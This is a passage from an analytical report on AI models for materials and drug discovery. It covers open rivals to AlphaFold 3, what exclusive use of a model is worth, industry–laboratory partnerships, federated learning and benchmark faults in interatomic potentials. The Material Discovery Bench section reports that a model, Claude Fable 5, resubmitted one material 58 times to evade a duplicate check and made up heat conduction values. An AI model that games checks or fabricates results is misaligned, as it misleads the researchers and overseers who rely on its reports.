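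Companies waited only eight more days for an alternative. In a preprint dated 19 November, *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024) presented a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that roughly matched AlphaFold 3's accuracy. They released its code, weights and data for any use. The work had taken them four months, according to MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*.

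OpenFold3 took longer. Its developers released a preview, also free for commercial use, on 28 October 2025 and added the training data in March 2026. Drug companies had helped to pay for the OpenFold project because they did not want to depend on Google, as Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* explains. DeepMind had given wealthy companies a reason to fund its competitors by refusing commercial users.

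DeepMind did keep part of its lead. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, a 2026 review, cites a test in which AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted how an antibody attaches to its target 47.9% of the time, well ahead of the other models. Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, was still slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3 in *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*. According to *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), AlphaFold 3's weights were still available only from DeepMind in November 2026, and users couldn't use the predictions commercially. Exclusive use of AlphaFold 3 may thus have been valuable to a company designing antibodies for more than two years, though for many other purposes the advantage lasted about six months.

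DeepMind let anyone use AlphaFold 2, which won two of its creators a share of a Nobel Prize. The free release reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team by August 2026, though many members had moved on more than a year earlier.

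The MIT team could match AlphaFold 3 because the paper explained the method in detail and the main training data, a collection of measured protein structures, was public. Both conditions hold for many interatomic potentials, and the leading model changes often. In September 2024, Orbital called Orb the world's most accurate model for designing materials. By June 2026, a Chinese potential, DPA4, led Matbench Discovery, a public ranking of such models, according to Xinhua's *China's new-generation large atomic model tops performance in materials discovery* (2026). DPA4's developers had already put an early version online for others to try. A developer who trained a model on private measurements or kept the method unpublished could expect a longer lead.

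### What the lead is worth

A laboratory can estimate what it would lose by publishing:

Value of exclusivity = yearly value of exclusivity × months of lead ÷ 12

The yearly value is the extra profit the laboratory makes from being the only one with the model. This is less than the model's full value because the laboratory can still use the model after publishing it. The lead runs from the day the laboratory could publish to the day a rival has something about as good.

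Suppose that exclusive use of a catalyst model is worth $2 million a year to a chemical company. Boltz-1 appeared 6.4 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper, and a lead of that length would be worth about $1.07 million. A lead of 17.7 months, the time OpenFold3 took, would be worth $2.95 million.

AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little supervision, are likely to shorten such leads because they are good at turning a published description into working code. They do less to speed up model training or laboratory experiments. Cleaning the training data was one of the hardest parts of building Boltz-1, and Jeremy Wohlwend, one of its lead developers, said "there are no shortcuts" to the knowledge it required. That was in 2024, and today's models can supply much of that knowledge.

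Boltz-1 allows a rough estimate of how much agents could shorten a lead. Its developers started about 2.4 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper and worked for four months, a lead of about 6.4 months for AlphaFold 3. If half of that work was programming, and agents did it in a tenth of the time, the work would take 2.2 months and the lead would fall to 4.6. Even instant programming would save only another 0.2 months, because the other half of the work would remain. The delay before anyone starts may shrink more, since a small team can now attempt a copy that would once have seemed too much work.

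| Case | Lead in months | Value at $2 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| A rival takes as long as OpenFold3 | 17.7 | $2.95 million |
| A rival takes as long as Boltz-1 | 6.4 | $1.07 million |
| Boltz-1 with coding agents (assumed) | 4.6 | $0.77 million |
| The same, with work starting at once (assumed) | 2.2 | $0.37 million |

The company should compare these figures with what it would lose by waiting to publish, such as outside improvements, new staff, or the chance to set a standard. If it estimates that loss at $600,000, withholding the model pays only when the lead lasts more than 3.6 months. It would then keep the model in the first three cases and publish in the last.

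The formula works badly when a short lead has lasting effects. A company that finds a catalyst in the second month and patents it may profit from it for up to 20 years, so it should count the value of likely patents separately.

### Where the scarcity lies

If anyone can soon get a good model, a laboratory's advantage has to come from something else. Material Discovery Bench, the test in which language models found more than 500 chip materials but only one recipe worth attempting, gives some evidence of what that might be. Discovered Materials asked seven general-purpose models to find electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which chip makers want so that they can stack memory on top of processors without overheating. Each candidate's calculated heat conduction, electrical behaviour and stiffness had to meet set thresholds, and its atomic vibrations had to indicate that the crystal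 would hold together.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of four such materials per run, and the weakest found 1.3. None of the seven models was built specifically for materials science.

An AI grader judged 81% of GPT-5.6 Sol's recipes to be critically flawed, along with 96% of Claude Opus 5's and all 43 of Kimi K3's. Specialists in making thin films wrote the grading criteria and checked the grader's marking. The most common fault was that the proposed steps had no reasonable chance of producing the intended crystal. Discovered Materials says that one laboratory run often costs hundreds of dollars. At $300 per run, trying 500 materials once would cost $150,000, nearly all of it spent on recipes the grader had judged critically flawed.

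The calculated candidates needed checking too. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating units, which the test's duplicate check did not catch. In another, it made up heat conduction values in 15 consecutive submissions. A laboratory that receives candidates from such a system needs people or programs that can find the false ones.

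These results cover one difficult kind of material and models from mid-2026, and newer models may write better recipes. A grader's verdict is also weaker evidence than a laboratory attempt. But the results are consistent with the failed syntheses that Di Gianluca and colleagues reported, and with Orbital's decision to build its business on products. Candidate materials are becoming easier to generate, while working recipes, and the equipment and skill to test them, are still scarce.

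For most laboratories, the synthesis recipes, measurements and records of failed experiments are more worth keeping than the model. Records of failures may be especially valuable, because a rival can't calculate them and few laboratories publish them. Discovered Materials made a similar choice when it gave away all of its calculated materials, including the one with a plausible recipe, which it is now trying to make in its laboratory.

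## Working through industrial and laboratory partners

A developer without a laboratory has to get recipes, measurements and records of failed experiments from someone else, and many do so through partnerships. The developer runs its model on a company's problem, and then the company or a laboratory paid by either party makes and tests what the model proposes. The developer usually keeps the model private. A contract sets out who may use the data, the improved model and any new material afterwards.

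### The steps of a partnership

Kemira, a Finnish company that sells water-treatment chemicals, began working with CuspAI in July 2025. Kemira wanted a way to remove PFAS, industrial chemicals that do not break down in the environment, from drinking water. According to Water Online's *New AI-Designed Materials Show Promising Potential To Remove 'Forever Chemicals'* (2026), Kemira asked for a material that would capture three particular PFAS molecules at concentrations below one part per billion, remain stable in water, and be affordable to make. CuspAI proposed metal-organic frameworks (MOFs).

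The company wants a problem that matters to its customers. The developer wants one that its model can handle, and preferably one that will teach the developer something useful for other customers. Putting numbers in the brief helps both sides agree later on whether the work succeeded. Kemira's public account gives a figure for concentration but none for cost or for how much PFAS a gram of material should hold.

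A company that partners with an AI developer has to share secrets, such as which materials it has already tried and why they failed. An ordinary confidentiality clause lets each side use the other's information only for the project, usually with an exception for anything already public or previously known to the recipient. The project-only limit leaves a gap for AI, because a developer could argue that training its model on the data was part of the project, and the trained model would still reflect the data after the project ended.

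The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC) licence for its database of crystal structures closes that gap. Customers may not use the data to train or fine-tune an AI system, or store embeddings of it, without a separate written agreement. They may briefly put data into an AI system to get an answer if the system's supplier has promised not to train on it. A company could ask a model developer for similar wording.

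Running the model creates the same conflict as the hosted services described earlier, because the developer wants to hide its weights and the company wants to hide its structures. A common solution is a private instance, a separate copy of the system with its own storage that other customers cannot reach. A private instance doesn't hide everything from the developer, whose scientists often need to see the problem to turn the company's brief into settings and filters.

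The two sides also want different experiments. The company would rather test only the few candidates most likely to become products. The developer wants to test more, including some that will probably fail, because a model trained only on successes can't learn where its predictions go wrong. The contract can set a number of tests and let the developer pay for more.

Finally, the laboratory returns its results. A report that a synthesis failed is of little use unless it includes the ingredients, temperatures and times, and what formed instead. Recording all this takes chemists' time, so the developer should agree on the format with the laboratory before the work starts and expect to pay for that time.

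### Dividing the rights

Contracts usually let each side keep what it brings to a project and set separate terms for what the project produces. Those terms vary widely in the Lambert Toolkit, a set of template contracts from the British government. In some templates, the university owns the results and the company gets a licence to use them. In the strictest, the company owns all the results and the university needs the company's permission to publish.

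These templates predate the current models and don't cover improved weights, which are the hardest to divide. Once a developer has trained a model on one partner's measurements, it can't simply remove them. It can retrain from an earlier copy, but this may be expensive and would also remove whatever it added later.

| What the partners divide | What the developer wants | What the company wants | A possible compromise |
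|---|---|---|---|
| The company's existing data | To train its general model on it | Use in this project only | The developer trains only the company's private copy |
| Test results, including failures | Full records that it can reuse | Secrecy, since failures show what it is working on | The developer may reuse failures after two or three years |
| Improved weights | To offer them to every customer | To keep them from competitors | The developer keeps the shared model and the company keeps its private copy |
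| Patents on new materials | A share of sales | Ownership | The company gets exclusive rights in its own industry and pays the developer when a product reaches agreed stages |
| Publication | Early papers that prove the model works | Delay or silence | The company has a fixed period, such as 60 days, to file patents first |

In Europe, an inventor who publishes before applying for a patent usually loses the right to one, so partners need to delay publication. A delay with a fixed end protects the patent, while a right to refuse publication altogether also lets the company hide a poor result.

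Exclusive rights work best with a deadline. A car company that owns the rights to a new membrane may have no interest in using it to clean water, and unless those rights have a deadline or are limited to the car industry, nobody else could develop the membrane for that purpose.

### What a finished collaboration produced

In the electrolyte search by Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Microsoft provided the models and the cloud computers, and the laboratory's chemists made and measured the materials. The partners narrowed 32.6 million candidates to 23, tried to make four compounds and produced one new one.

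That compound, Na₂LiYCl₆, contains a third as much lithium as the known electrolyte Li₃YCl₆, because sodium replaces two of the three lithium atoms. This could make it cheaper, but its conductivity fell far short of the simulated value. Microsoft could still show customers a search that ended in a real material, and the laboratory had a new compound to study. Other scientists can check the result because the partners published the structure, the measurements and the failed attempts.

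Kemira and CuspAI have published much less. They report a search of about 300 trillion possible structures, more than 5,000 designs with calculated properties, and about 20 candidates for further development. They do not report making any of them. The 300 trillion figure more likely describes the range of structures that the generative model could have proposed than the number examined individually. Examining that many in six months would mean processing about 19 million a second, which is far too fast for a useful simulation of each.

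The partners say they reduced years of work to six months. When they announced the project, Water Online (2025) reported that materials discovery can take up to a decade and that AI can shorten it to as little as six months. But the initial work was entirely digital, and CuspAI's candidates still need synthesis and testing. A fair comparison would be with the time Kemira's chemists need to list 20 candidates.

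### CuspAI's AI Materials Foundry

CuspAI launched the AI Materials Foundry on 20 July 2026. *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the same day that it had raised $450 million at a $2.6 billion valuation. The launch announcement in North American Clean Energy lists 49 founding members: 31 companies, 15 laboratories and three data suppliers.

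At least a dozen of the companies make chips or the equipment and chemicals for making them, including Samsung, Kioxia, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Others include Hyundai, Goodyear, 3M and Kemira. The laboratories include the Belgian chip research centre imec, the Technical University of Denmark and A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency. A*STAR also has a separate multi-year agreement with CuspAI to combine CuspAI's models with automated synthesis.

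The members want different things. Mitsui Chemicals says in CuspAI's *Join the materials discovery revolution* that it hopes to "structurally strengthen our competitive advantage" and bring the technology in-house. Laboratories offer equipment and expertise, and gain access to industrial problems. The Henry Royce Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for advanced materials, says it will contribute its facilities and networks, and that it hopes to speed up the commercial use of research.

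A project starts when a company specifies what it needs, such as a polymer below a certain cost. CuspAI's platform, MIRA, generates candidates, predicts their properties and picks the most promising. It then plans a synthesis that suits the equipment available in the network and sends the work to a laboratory chosen for its abilities, location and capacity. MIRA uses the results to improve its predictions.

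This routing gives a small company access to far more equipment than it could buy, but it also lets a third organisation see the recipe. BASF has been the majority owner of one laboratory in the network, the German testing company hte, since 2008. Johnson Matthey and Umicore, which have competed with BASF in catalysts, are also members. A company in their position would want the right to approve each laboratory before MIRA sends it any work.

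CuspAI promises to protect each partner's data in a private instance, but it also says that every validated result returned through Foundry projects adds to its data advantage. Both statements can be true if results improve only the private copy of the partner that paid for them, or if partners agree to share some results. In its announcement, CuspAI doesn't say which applies. The difference matters to Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, which sell competing machines, because a shared model trained on one company's experiments could help the other.

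Some members also own part of CuspAI. NVIDIA's venture arm, Samsung and Hyundai are investors, and LaPedus's *CuspAI, Others Form Materials Discovery Foundry* reports that AMD's venture arm is too. Lam Research's chairman is one of CuspAI's advisers. Kioxia competes with Samsung in memory chips, so it has good reason to ask what investors and advisers can see, though none of this shows that anyone has misused a secret.

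Much of the simulation software is open. The Foundry calculates energies and forces with Meta's UMA and runs its simulations with kUPS, an open-source toolkit that CuspAI built with NVIDIA. CuspAI had already worked with Meta and Georgia Tech on OpenDAC, a dataset of more than 100 million data points on materials that could absorb carbon dioxide from air, according to Fortune's *CuspAI raises 100 million in new venture capital funding* (2025).

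Outsiders can use these parts without joining. *A GPU-Native Nested Sampling Framework for Finite-Temperature Materials Modelling* (2026), a paper on simulating materials at realistic temperatures, cites UMA and the public kUPS code. CuspAI has little to lose from sharing these parts because its competitors could already simulate atoms with other free tools. It keeps MIRA and the experimental data private.

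Under the lawsuit clause in Meta's public licence, described earlier, a Foundry member might lose access to UMA by defending a patent on a material found with the model. Members should ask whether CuspAI has separate terms with Meta and whether those terms cover them.

### Periodic Labs and its own laboratory

Periodic Labs, a Californian start-up, chose to build its own laboratory instead of assembling a network of partners. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led the work on GNoME, a Google DeepMind project that went no further than predicting 2.2 million new crystal structures. Cubuk told Physics Today, in *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI*, that theory and simulation were not enough and that building a laboratory inside a big software company was difficult.

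Periodic's first laboratory mixes powders and heats them until they react. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, a June 2026 analysis for investors, explains that the method is cheap, suits many superconductors and magnets, and needs only simple robots. Cubuk compares the robots' skill to that of coffee-making robots in airports. The company predicts a material, makes it, measures it and trains its model on the results.

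Periodic owns its laboratory, so it controls what its chemists record. Fedus said that published papers leave out important details and almost never report failures, according to *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Periodic therefore records the hypothesis, procedure and result of each experiment. It once asked its scientists to wear cameras, but they disliked this, so they now record voice notes and upload their notebooks.

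The laboratory soon produced more data than its staff could interpret. In September 2026 Periodic released Neon, a model with about a trillion parameters that interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, which chemists use to identify the crystals that have formed in a sample. The company trained it further on data from its own laboratory, and it scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test that Periodic designed. This is good evidence that private measurements can improve a model at a specific laboratory task, but weaker evidence about whether Periodic can find better materials.

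Periodic sells its help to other companies. *Investing in Periodic Labs*, by a16z, one of Periodic's investors, mentions customers in space, defence and semiconductors, including chip makers with overheating problems. Contrary Research expects Periodic to train models on customers' own data as well, so Periodic will face the same questions about improved weights as CuspAI.

A single laboratory can repeat an experiment under the same conditions hundreds of times, which is difficult across 15 institutions. But powder synthesis can't produce most MOFs or polymers, and a material that works as a powder may behave differently as the thin film a chip maker needs. The Foundry covers more methods. Periodic also has to pay for its laboratory when it has few customers, while CuspAI can send less work to its partners.

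### The Genesis Mission

Governments can organise partnerships around laboratories they already own. In November 2025 the US president ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, a programme to connect the country's national laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data with AI. AZoM's *SLAC’S Premier Facilities And Record-Setting Datasets Fuel DOE Genesis Mission* (2026) says the mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years.

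A month after the order, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Periodic Labs. In October 2026 it funded a catalysis project under SLAC, a national laboratory in California. SLAC is also involved in eight other Genesis projects, in fields such as quantum materials and microelectronics (SLAC, 2026). Caltech's *DOE Funds AI-Driven Catalyst Discovery Project as Part of Genesis Mission* (2026) describes catalyst research that builds on an existing programme on making fuels with sunlight.

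The government chooses the broad problems, and public money pays for much of the work. The government's rules already offer companies a choice about secrecy. Scientists who intend to publish can generally use the department's X-ray sources for free, while a company that wants to keep its results private pays the full cost. In a joint research agreement with a national laboratory, a company can keep certain results confidential for up to five years and choose an exclusive licence to inventions by the laboratory's staff in an agreed field. The government keeps a free licence for its own use.

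These rules make the bargain much easier to see than in a private network. The presidential order also required the department to set policies for inventions from AI-directed experiments. After a year the programme had started nearly 300 projects, according to a Bloomberg item listed on AIAIAI.FYI's *Science* page. It will take years to see which of them lead to useful materials.

### Improving a shared model without pooling data

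Federated learning lets competing companies train a better model together without showing each other their data. A coordinator sends every company the same model, and each company trains its copy on its own computers. The companies return the changed weights, and the coordinator averages them and sends out the new version for another round.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave more influence to participants with more data:

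New weight = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here w₁ is the value of a weight after the first company's training, and n₁ is the number of examples that company used. If the first company has 30,000 measurements and arrives at 0.8, and the second has 10,000 and arrives at 0.4, the new weight is 0.7.

The returned weights can still reveal something about the data. An attacker might use a model's behavior to test whether a particular molecule was in its training data. Companies can reduce this risk with secure aggregation, in which each company adds random numbers to its weights before sending them. The companies choose these numbers to cancel out in the total, so the coordinator learns only the average.

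In MELLODDY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022, ten drug companies, including Novartis, Bayer and AstraZeneca, jointly trained models to predict the properties of molecules. They used more than 2.6 billion data points from 21 million molecules (Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues, *MELLODDY*, 2023). The companies shared the part of the model that learns to represent molecules. Each company kept private the part that turns this representation into predictions for its own tests, so competitors did not learn what it was testing for.

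All ten companies got better predictions overall from the shared model than from their own data alone, but the gains were modest. According to the project's published results, the shared model was about 4% better at sorting molecules into active and inactive, and about 2% better at estimating how active they were. The range of molecules for which it could make confident predictions grew by 10%. Adding more data continued to improve the results, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

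The gains were much larger for safety tests and for tests of how the body absorbs and removes a drug. Drug companies run many of the same tests in these areas, which probably explains why they could learn more from one another. Materials companies might also benefit more for standard measurements, such as heat resistance, than for a test that only one company uses. MELLODDY cost about €18 million, so a small group of companies would need either a much cheaper system or a very valuable prediction.

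Later projects use simpler arrangements. Apheris, which sells software for running OpenFold3, also manages a network in which drug companies improve that model with their private structures of proteins bound to drug-like molecules. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson were the first members, and Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda had joined by October 2025. Each company holds structures that the public collection lacks, so the members may gain more than the MELLODDY partners did. To show that sharing helps, the shared model would have to beat a version that one company has fine-tuned alone.

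In September 2025 the drug company Eli Lilly launched TuneLab, which lets small biotechnology companies use models trained on Lilly's data. Lilly says this data cost more than $1 billion to produce. In exchange, the companies contribute training data through federated learning. By early 2026 Lilly had also arranged to offer TuneLab through the software of Schrödinger, whose programs many drug chemists already use. Small companies get predictions from models they could not afford to develop, but Lilly sets the terms and gains from every contribution.

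In federated learning, each partner keeps its own raw data, but the partners still have to agree on who owns the improved model, whether a partner that leaves may keep its copy, and what happens if a partner contributes bad data.

### How partnerships go wrong

Partners can make claims that nobody else can check. CuspAI announced in July 2026 that it had given Kemira 20 "validated" candidates "for further testing and validation". Kemira mentioned no laboratory test in its account two months earlier, so "validated" probably refers to calculations. This matters because, in Jaffrelot Inizan and colleagues' work on MOFs, chemists doubted many of the molecules that a program had rated as possible to make. A warning sign is an announcement that gives the size of the search but not the number of materials made. Partners can protect a recipe and still let an independent laboratory measure a sample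 and publish the result.

Companies also have a reason to hide failed experiments, which can show competitors what a company is working on. In a network that keeps each customer's instance strictly private, one laboratory could spend weeks repeating a synthesis that had already failed for another customer. The contract should specify who may use records of failures and when they stop being secret, because otherwise they will probably not be shared.

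Exclusive agreements can also block work unrelated to the partners. CuspAI says it has exclusive rights to train AI on CCDC's Cambridge Structural Database and the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database. The two databases hold the measured structures of most known crystals, many of them from publicly funded research. Under CCDC's standard licence, other customers need its written consent to train on its data, and an exclusive deal with CuspAI may prevent CCDC from giving that consent.

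A university group could then read the database and publish results from it, but not use it to train an open model. Developers can instead use the Crystallography Open Database, a free collection of more than half a million structures, and the large sets of calculated structures that Meta and others have published, though these don't contain everything in the commercial databases. The announcement gives no end date for CuspAI's rights and doesn't mention an exception for academic work. An owner of scientific data could limit a company's exclusive rights to a few years and a particular industry and still earn money from the agreement.

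A start-up with few customers may let them decide what it works on. If one chip maker provides most of its income, the start-up will find it hard to refuse when that customer demands wider exclusive rights or wants to stop a publication. Contrary Research reports that Periodic's early customers were in the semiconductor industry, and that investors were discussing a valuation of $7 billion for the company in March 2026. Schrödinger, which had sales of $256 million in 2025, had a market value of $1.1 billion in June. A valuation as far ahead of sales as Periodic's puts pressure on a company to announce discoveries early.

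Customers depend on the start-up too. It could fail, or a customer's competitor could buy it, along with the models it trained on that customer's data. A company joining such a partnership should have the right to recover its data and results, to keep running its private copy for a set period, and to end the agreement if the start-up changes owners.

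## Getting and using feedback from outside users

Outside users usually report a model's faults in public, in papers and rankings that the developer doesn't control, whereas a partner reports them to the developer in private. Since 2022, outside users have found serious faults in several leading interatomic potentials, and chemists have challenged three well-known claims of new materials.

### Matbench Discovery

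The best-known public ranking of potentials is Matbench Discovery. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues designed its main task to copy a real search for new crystals (*A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*, 2025). Each model receives about 215,000 structures, which other researchers made by swapping elements in known crystals. The model relaxes each structure, predicts its energy, and classifies the crystal as stable if no combination of known competing compounds has a lower energy. According to DFT, about 33,000 are stable.

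The main score, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's predicted stable crystals that are actually stable, and recall is the share of all stable crystals that the model finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect model has an F1 score of 1, and random labelling scores 0.185. Riebesell and colleagues chose F1 over the average energy error because many crystals lie close to the line between stable and unstable. A model with a small average error can still misclassify thousands of them, and a laboratory may then waste time trying to make unstable ones.

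CHGNet, a potential from March 2023, has a precision of 0.514 and a recall of 0.758, which gives an F1 of 0.613. It classifies about 48,700 crystals as stable, 23,700 of them incorrectly. The leader in late November 2026, a version of DPA-4.1, has an F1 of 0.935 and classifies about 33,300 crystals as stable, 2,300 of them incorrectly.

| Date added | Model | F1 | Structures in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
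| September 2022 | M3GNet | 0.569 | 188,000 |
| March 2023 | CHGNet | 0.613 | 1.58 million |
| July 2023 | MACE-MP-0 | 0.669 | 1.58 million |
| February 2024 | Google DeepMind's GNoME potential | 0.829 | 89 million, private |
| October 2024 | Orb v2 | 0.880 | 32 million |
| October 2024 | Meta's eqV2 M | 0.917 | 102 million |
| March 2025 | Meta's eSEN | 0.925 | 113 million |
| October 2026 | DPA-4.1 | 0.935 | 113 million |

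Scores rose quickly until October 2024 and have gained only 0.018 since. Large companies are also no longer the only leaders. In February 2026 a Swiss university laboratory took first place on a ranking that Meta's models had long dominated, according to EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026). The laboratory's model had dropped to eighth by late November.

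### How much credit open comparison deserves

Some of the gain came from larger training sets. Comparing models trained on the same 1.58 million structures separates this from the effect of better design. Among these models, scores on Matbench Discovery rose from 0.613 for CHGNet to 0.863 for EquiformerV3 in April 2026, about three-quarters of the distance from CHGNet to the current leader. Training EquiformerV3 on the larger public datasets raised its score by another 0.068.

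Better design doesn't explain all of the first gain either, because EquiformerV3 has 30 million parameters and CHGNet has about 400,000. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026) compares small, medium and large versions of two designs, and their errors fall along a predictable curve as the models grow. A team with enough computers could have made the part of the progress that came from larger models without any ranking.

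The ranking probably helped with design, because developers could see which published ideas worked on the same test. Nobody can say how much it helped, since there is no similar field without a ranking for comparison. The ranking also made private work easier to judge. DeepMind trained its GNoME potential on 89 million private structures, and Orbital beat its score eight months later with 32 million public ones. Meta matched it after 13 months with a model trained on only 1.58 million.

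### Why the ranking gained a thermal-conductivity test

A crystal's stability depends mainly on its energy when the atoms are at rest, but most uses of a potential also depend on how the energy changes as the atoms move. The slope of the energy gives the forces on the atoms. Its curvature around their resting positions gives the frequencies at which they vibrate, and changes in that curvature determine how the vibrations scatter one another. These vibrations, called phonons, carry most of the heat through an insulating crystal, so a potential has to get the slope, the curvature and the changes in curvature right to predict thermal conductivity for the right reasons.

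Póta, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Thermal Conductivity Predictions with Foundation Atomistic Models*, built a test from 103 crystals of two elements each. The potential relaxes a crystal, and a program then shifts its atoms slightly, records the predicted forces and works out the conductivity at 300 kelvin, about room temperature. The group found that errors could cancel out. For beryllium telluride, MACE-MP-0 got the contributions of individual vibrations wrong but the total nearly right. The score therefore compares the vibrations one by one:

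κSRME = 2 × (sum over all vibrations of |model − DFT|) ÷ (model total + DFT total)

The score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Suppose DFT calculates contributions of 6 and 4 from two vibrations, and a model predicts 4 and 6. Both totals are 10, so comparing the totals would show no error, but κSRME is 2 × (2 + 2) ÷ 20, or 0.4.

The group offered its test to Matbench Discovery. Janosh Riebesell, who maintains the ranking, says in *AI for Materials Needs to Be More Physics-Aware* (Neff, 2026) that the test "revealed large performance gaps between models that looked nearly identical" on stability. Matbench Discovery's *MLFF Phonon Modeling Metrics* lists scores of 1.77 for Meta's eqV2 M and about 1.73 for Orb v2, both close to the worst possible. MACE-MP-0 has a better score, 0.68, though it is far behind both on stability.

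Conductivity now makes up 40% of the overall score, F1 50%, and the accuracy of relaxed structures 10%. In late November eqV2 M ranked 42nd of the 49 models listed, although it would have ranked 13th on F1 alone. The best conductivity score was 0.065.

Gábor Csányi, one of the test's four authors, leads the group behind MACE, so the test could favour MACE. But a separate group in Germany found the same weakness with a different test, and Orbital later did very well on the first test.

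### Forces that were too weak

The first universal potentials made atoms too easy to move. In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0 on 1,000 crystals. They simulated each crystal at 1,000 kelvin, took ten high-energy arrangements of its atoms, and plotted the predicted forces against those from DFT. A slope of 0.8 on such a plot means the predicted forces are 20% too weak on average. For all three models, the slope was below 1 in more than 90% of the crystals.

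The same fault made ions appear to move through crystals too easily. Deng and colleagues checked 470 paths that a magnesium ion could take. The average error in the energy barrier was 0.30 electronvolts for MACE-MP-0 and 0.49 for M3GNet, and most of the predicted barriers were too low. The hopping rate depends exponentially on the barrier, so a barrier 0.30 electronvolts too low makes an ion appear to hop about 100,000 times too often at room temperature. Someone using such a potential to look for battery electrolytes could easily pick poor conductors.

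The problem came from the training data, which was mostly from DFT relaxations. Atoms in these relaxations are already close to their resting positions, so the data included few examples of strong forces. Because the error nearly always went in the same direction, a correction based on a single additional DFT calculation removed much of it.

These testers were not complete outsiders, since some of them had built CHGNet. But they could test MACE-MP-0 alongside their own model only because its weights were public. Developers have since trained on data with more atoms far from rest, such as Meta's OMat24. In *Orb-v3*, Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues (2025) report that the average error in a crystal's highest vibration frequency was 31 kelvin for a MACE model trained on older data and 17 for one trained on OMat24. (Phonon researchers often give frequencies in kelvin.)

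### Forces that did not follow from an energy

In nature, the force on an atom is the slope of the energy, so atoms that move around a loop and return to their starting positions neither gain nor lose energy. Most potentials guarantee this by predicting the energy and calculating the forces from it. These potentials are called conservative. Orb's developers chose to predict the forces directly, as a separate output. According to *Orb* (Neumann, Gin and colleagues, 2024), this halves the computation needed for forces. Meta's eqV2 M also predicts forces directly.

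Orb and eqV2 M both predicted stability very well, and in December 2024 they held the top two places on Matbench Discovery. That month a group in Bochum published *Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials are Ready for Phonons* (Loew, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which tested seven potentials on the vibrations of about 10,000 semiconductors. Orb and eqV2 M predicted the volumes of relaxed crystals best, with about a third of the error of the next model, but their predictions of vibrations were badly wrong. The average error in the highest frequency was 291 kelvin for Orb and 780 for eqV2 M, against 17 for Microsoft's MatterSim. For most of the materials, the highest frequency is between 500 and 2,000 kelvin.

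An imaginary vibrational frequency in a calculation means that a crystal's atoms are predicted to move away from their positions instead of vibrating around them. Of the crystals that DFT predicts to be stable by this test, Orb wrongly predicted 85% to be unstable, and eqV2 M 93%. Many searches use this test as a filter, and with either model it would have removed most of the stable candidates.

Orbital released the third version of Orb four months later and published both conservative and direct models. One conservative version, trained on OMat24, scored 0.22 on the conductivity test, compared with 1.73 for Orb v2, and its average error in the highest frequency was 7 kelvin. It was also much slower, running 28 steps a second for 1,000 atoms, compared with about 217 for the fastest direct version.

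Orbital accepted that direct forces may not conserve energy but disputed that a good potential always needs conservative ones. Rhodes and colleagues point to a direct version that scored 0.35 on conductivity, far better than Orb v2. But they trained that version on the predictions of a conservative model, because direct models trained on the same DFT data had fitted the forces too closely. Two direct versions trained only on DFT results from OMat24 scored worse, at 0.47 and 0.58. The conductivity test also doesn't measure how much energy a long simulation gains or loses, which was the critics' other concern. Direct versions are therefore better suited to quick screening than to long simulations in which energy has to stay constant.

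Meta also changed its approach. Wood and colleagues first trained the small and medium UMA models to predict forces directly, which is faster, then removed the direct force output and trained them to calculate forces from the energy. The largest UMA model, which they describe as a proof of principle, still predicts forces directly.

### UMA's size-scaling fault

The first small UMA did not always predict twice the energy for two separate copies of a molecule as for one. A chemist could mistake the difference for an attraction between the molecules.

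Meta doesn't say who found this fault or how large the errors were, so it can't count as evidence that outsiders find what developers miss. Anyone with the weights, including Meta, could have found the fault in minutes.

A fuller notice would help users. A group that published results with the first version needs to know which kinds of calculation the fault affects, and by how much, to decide whether to repeat its calculations.

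### What outsiders have found since

Newer tests measure how far the potentials generalise beyond their training data. In *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (2026) trained models on some molecules and tested them on others built from the same parts. In one task, the training set contained alcohols and aldehydes, and the test set contained carboxylic acids, which combine the chemical groups found in both.

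Errors on the new molecules were often ten times as large as on the familiar ones. UMA and MACE-MP-0 were pretrained on millions of structures and then given the same extra training, but they did no better overall than models trained from scratch. Both could still work well on molecules closer to their original training data. But a drug company that fine-tunes a potential on one family of molecules should test it again before using it on another.

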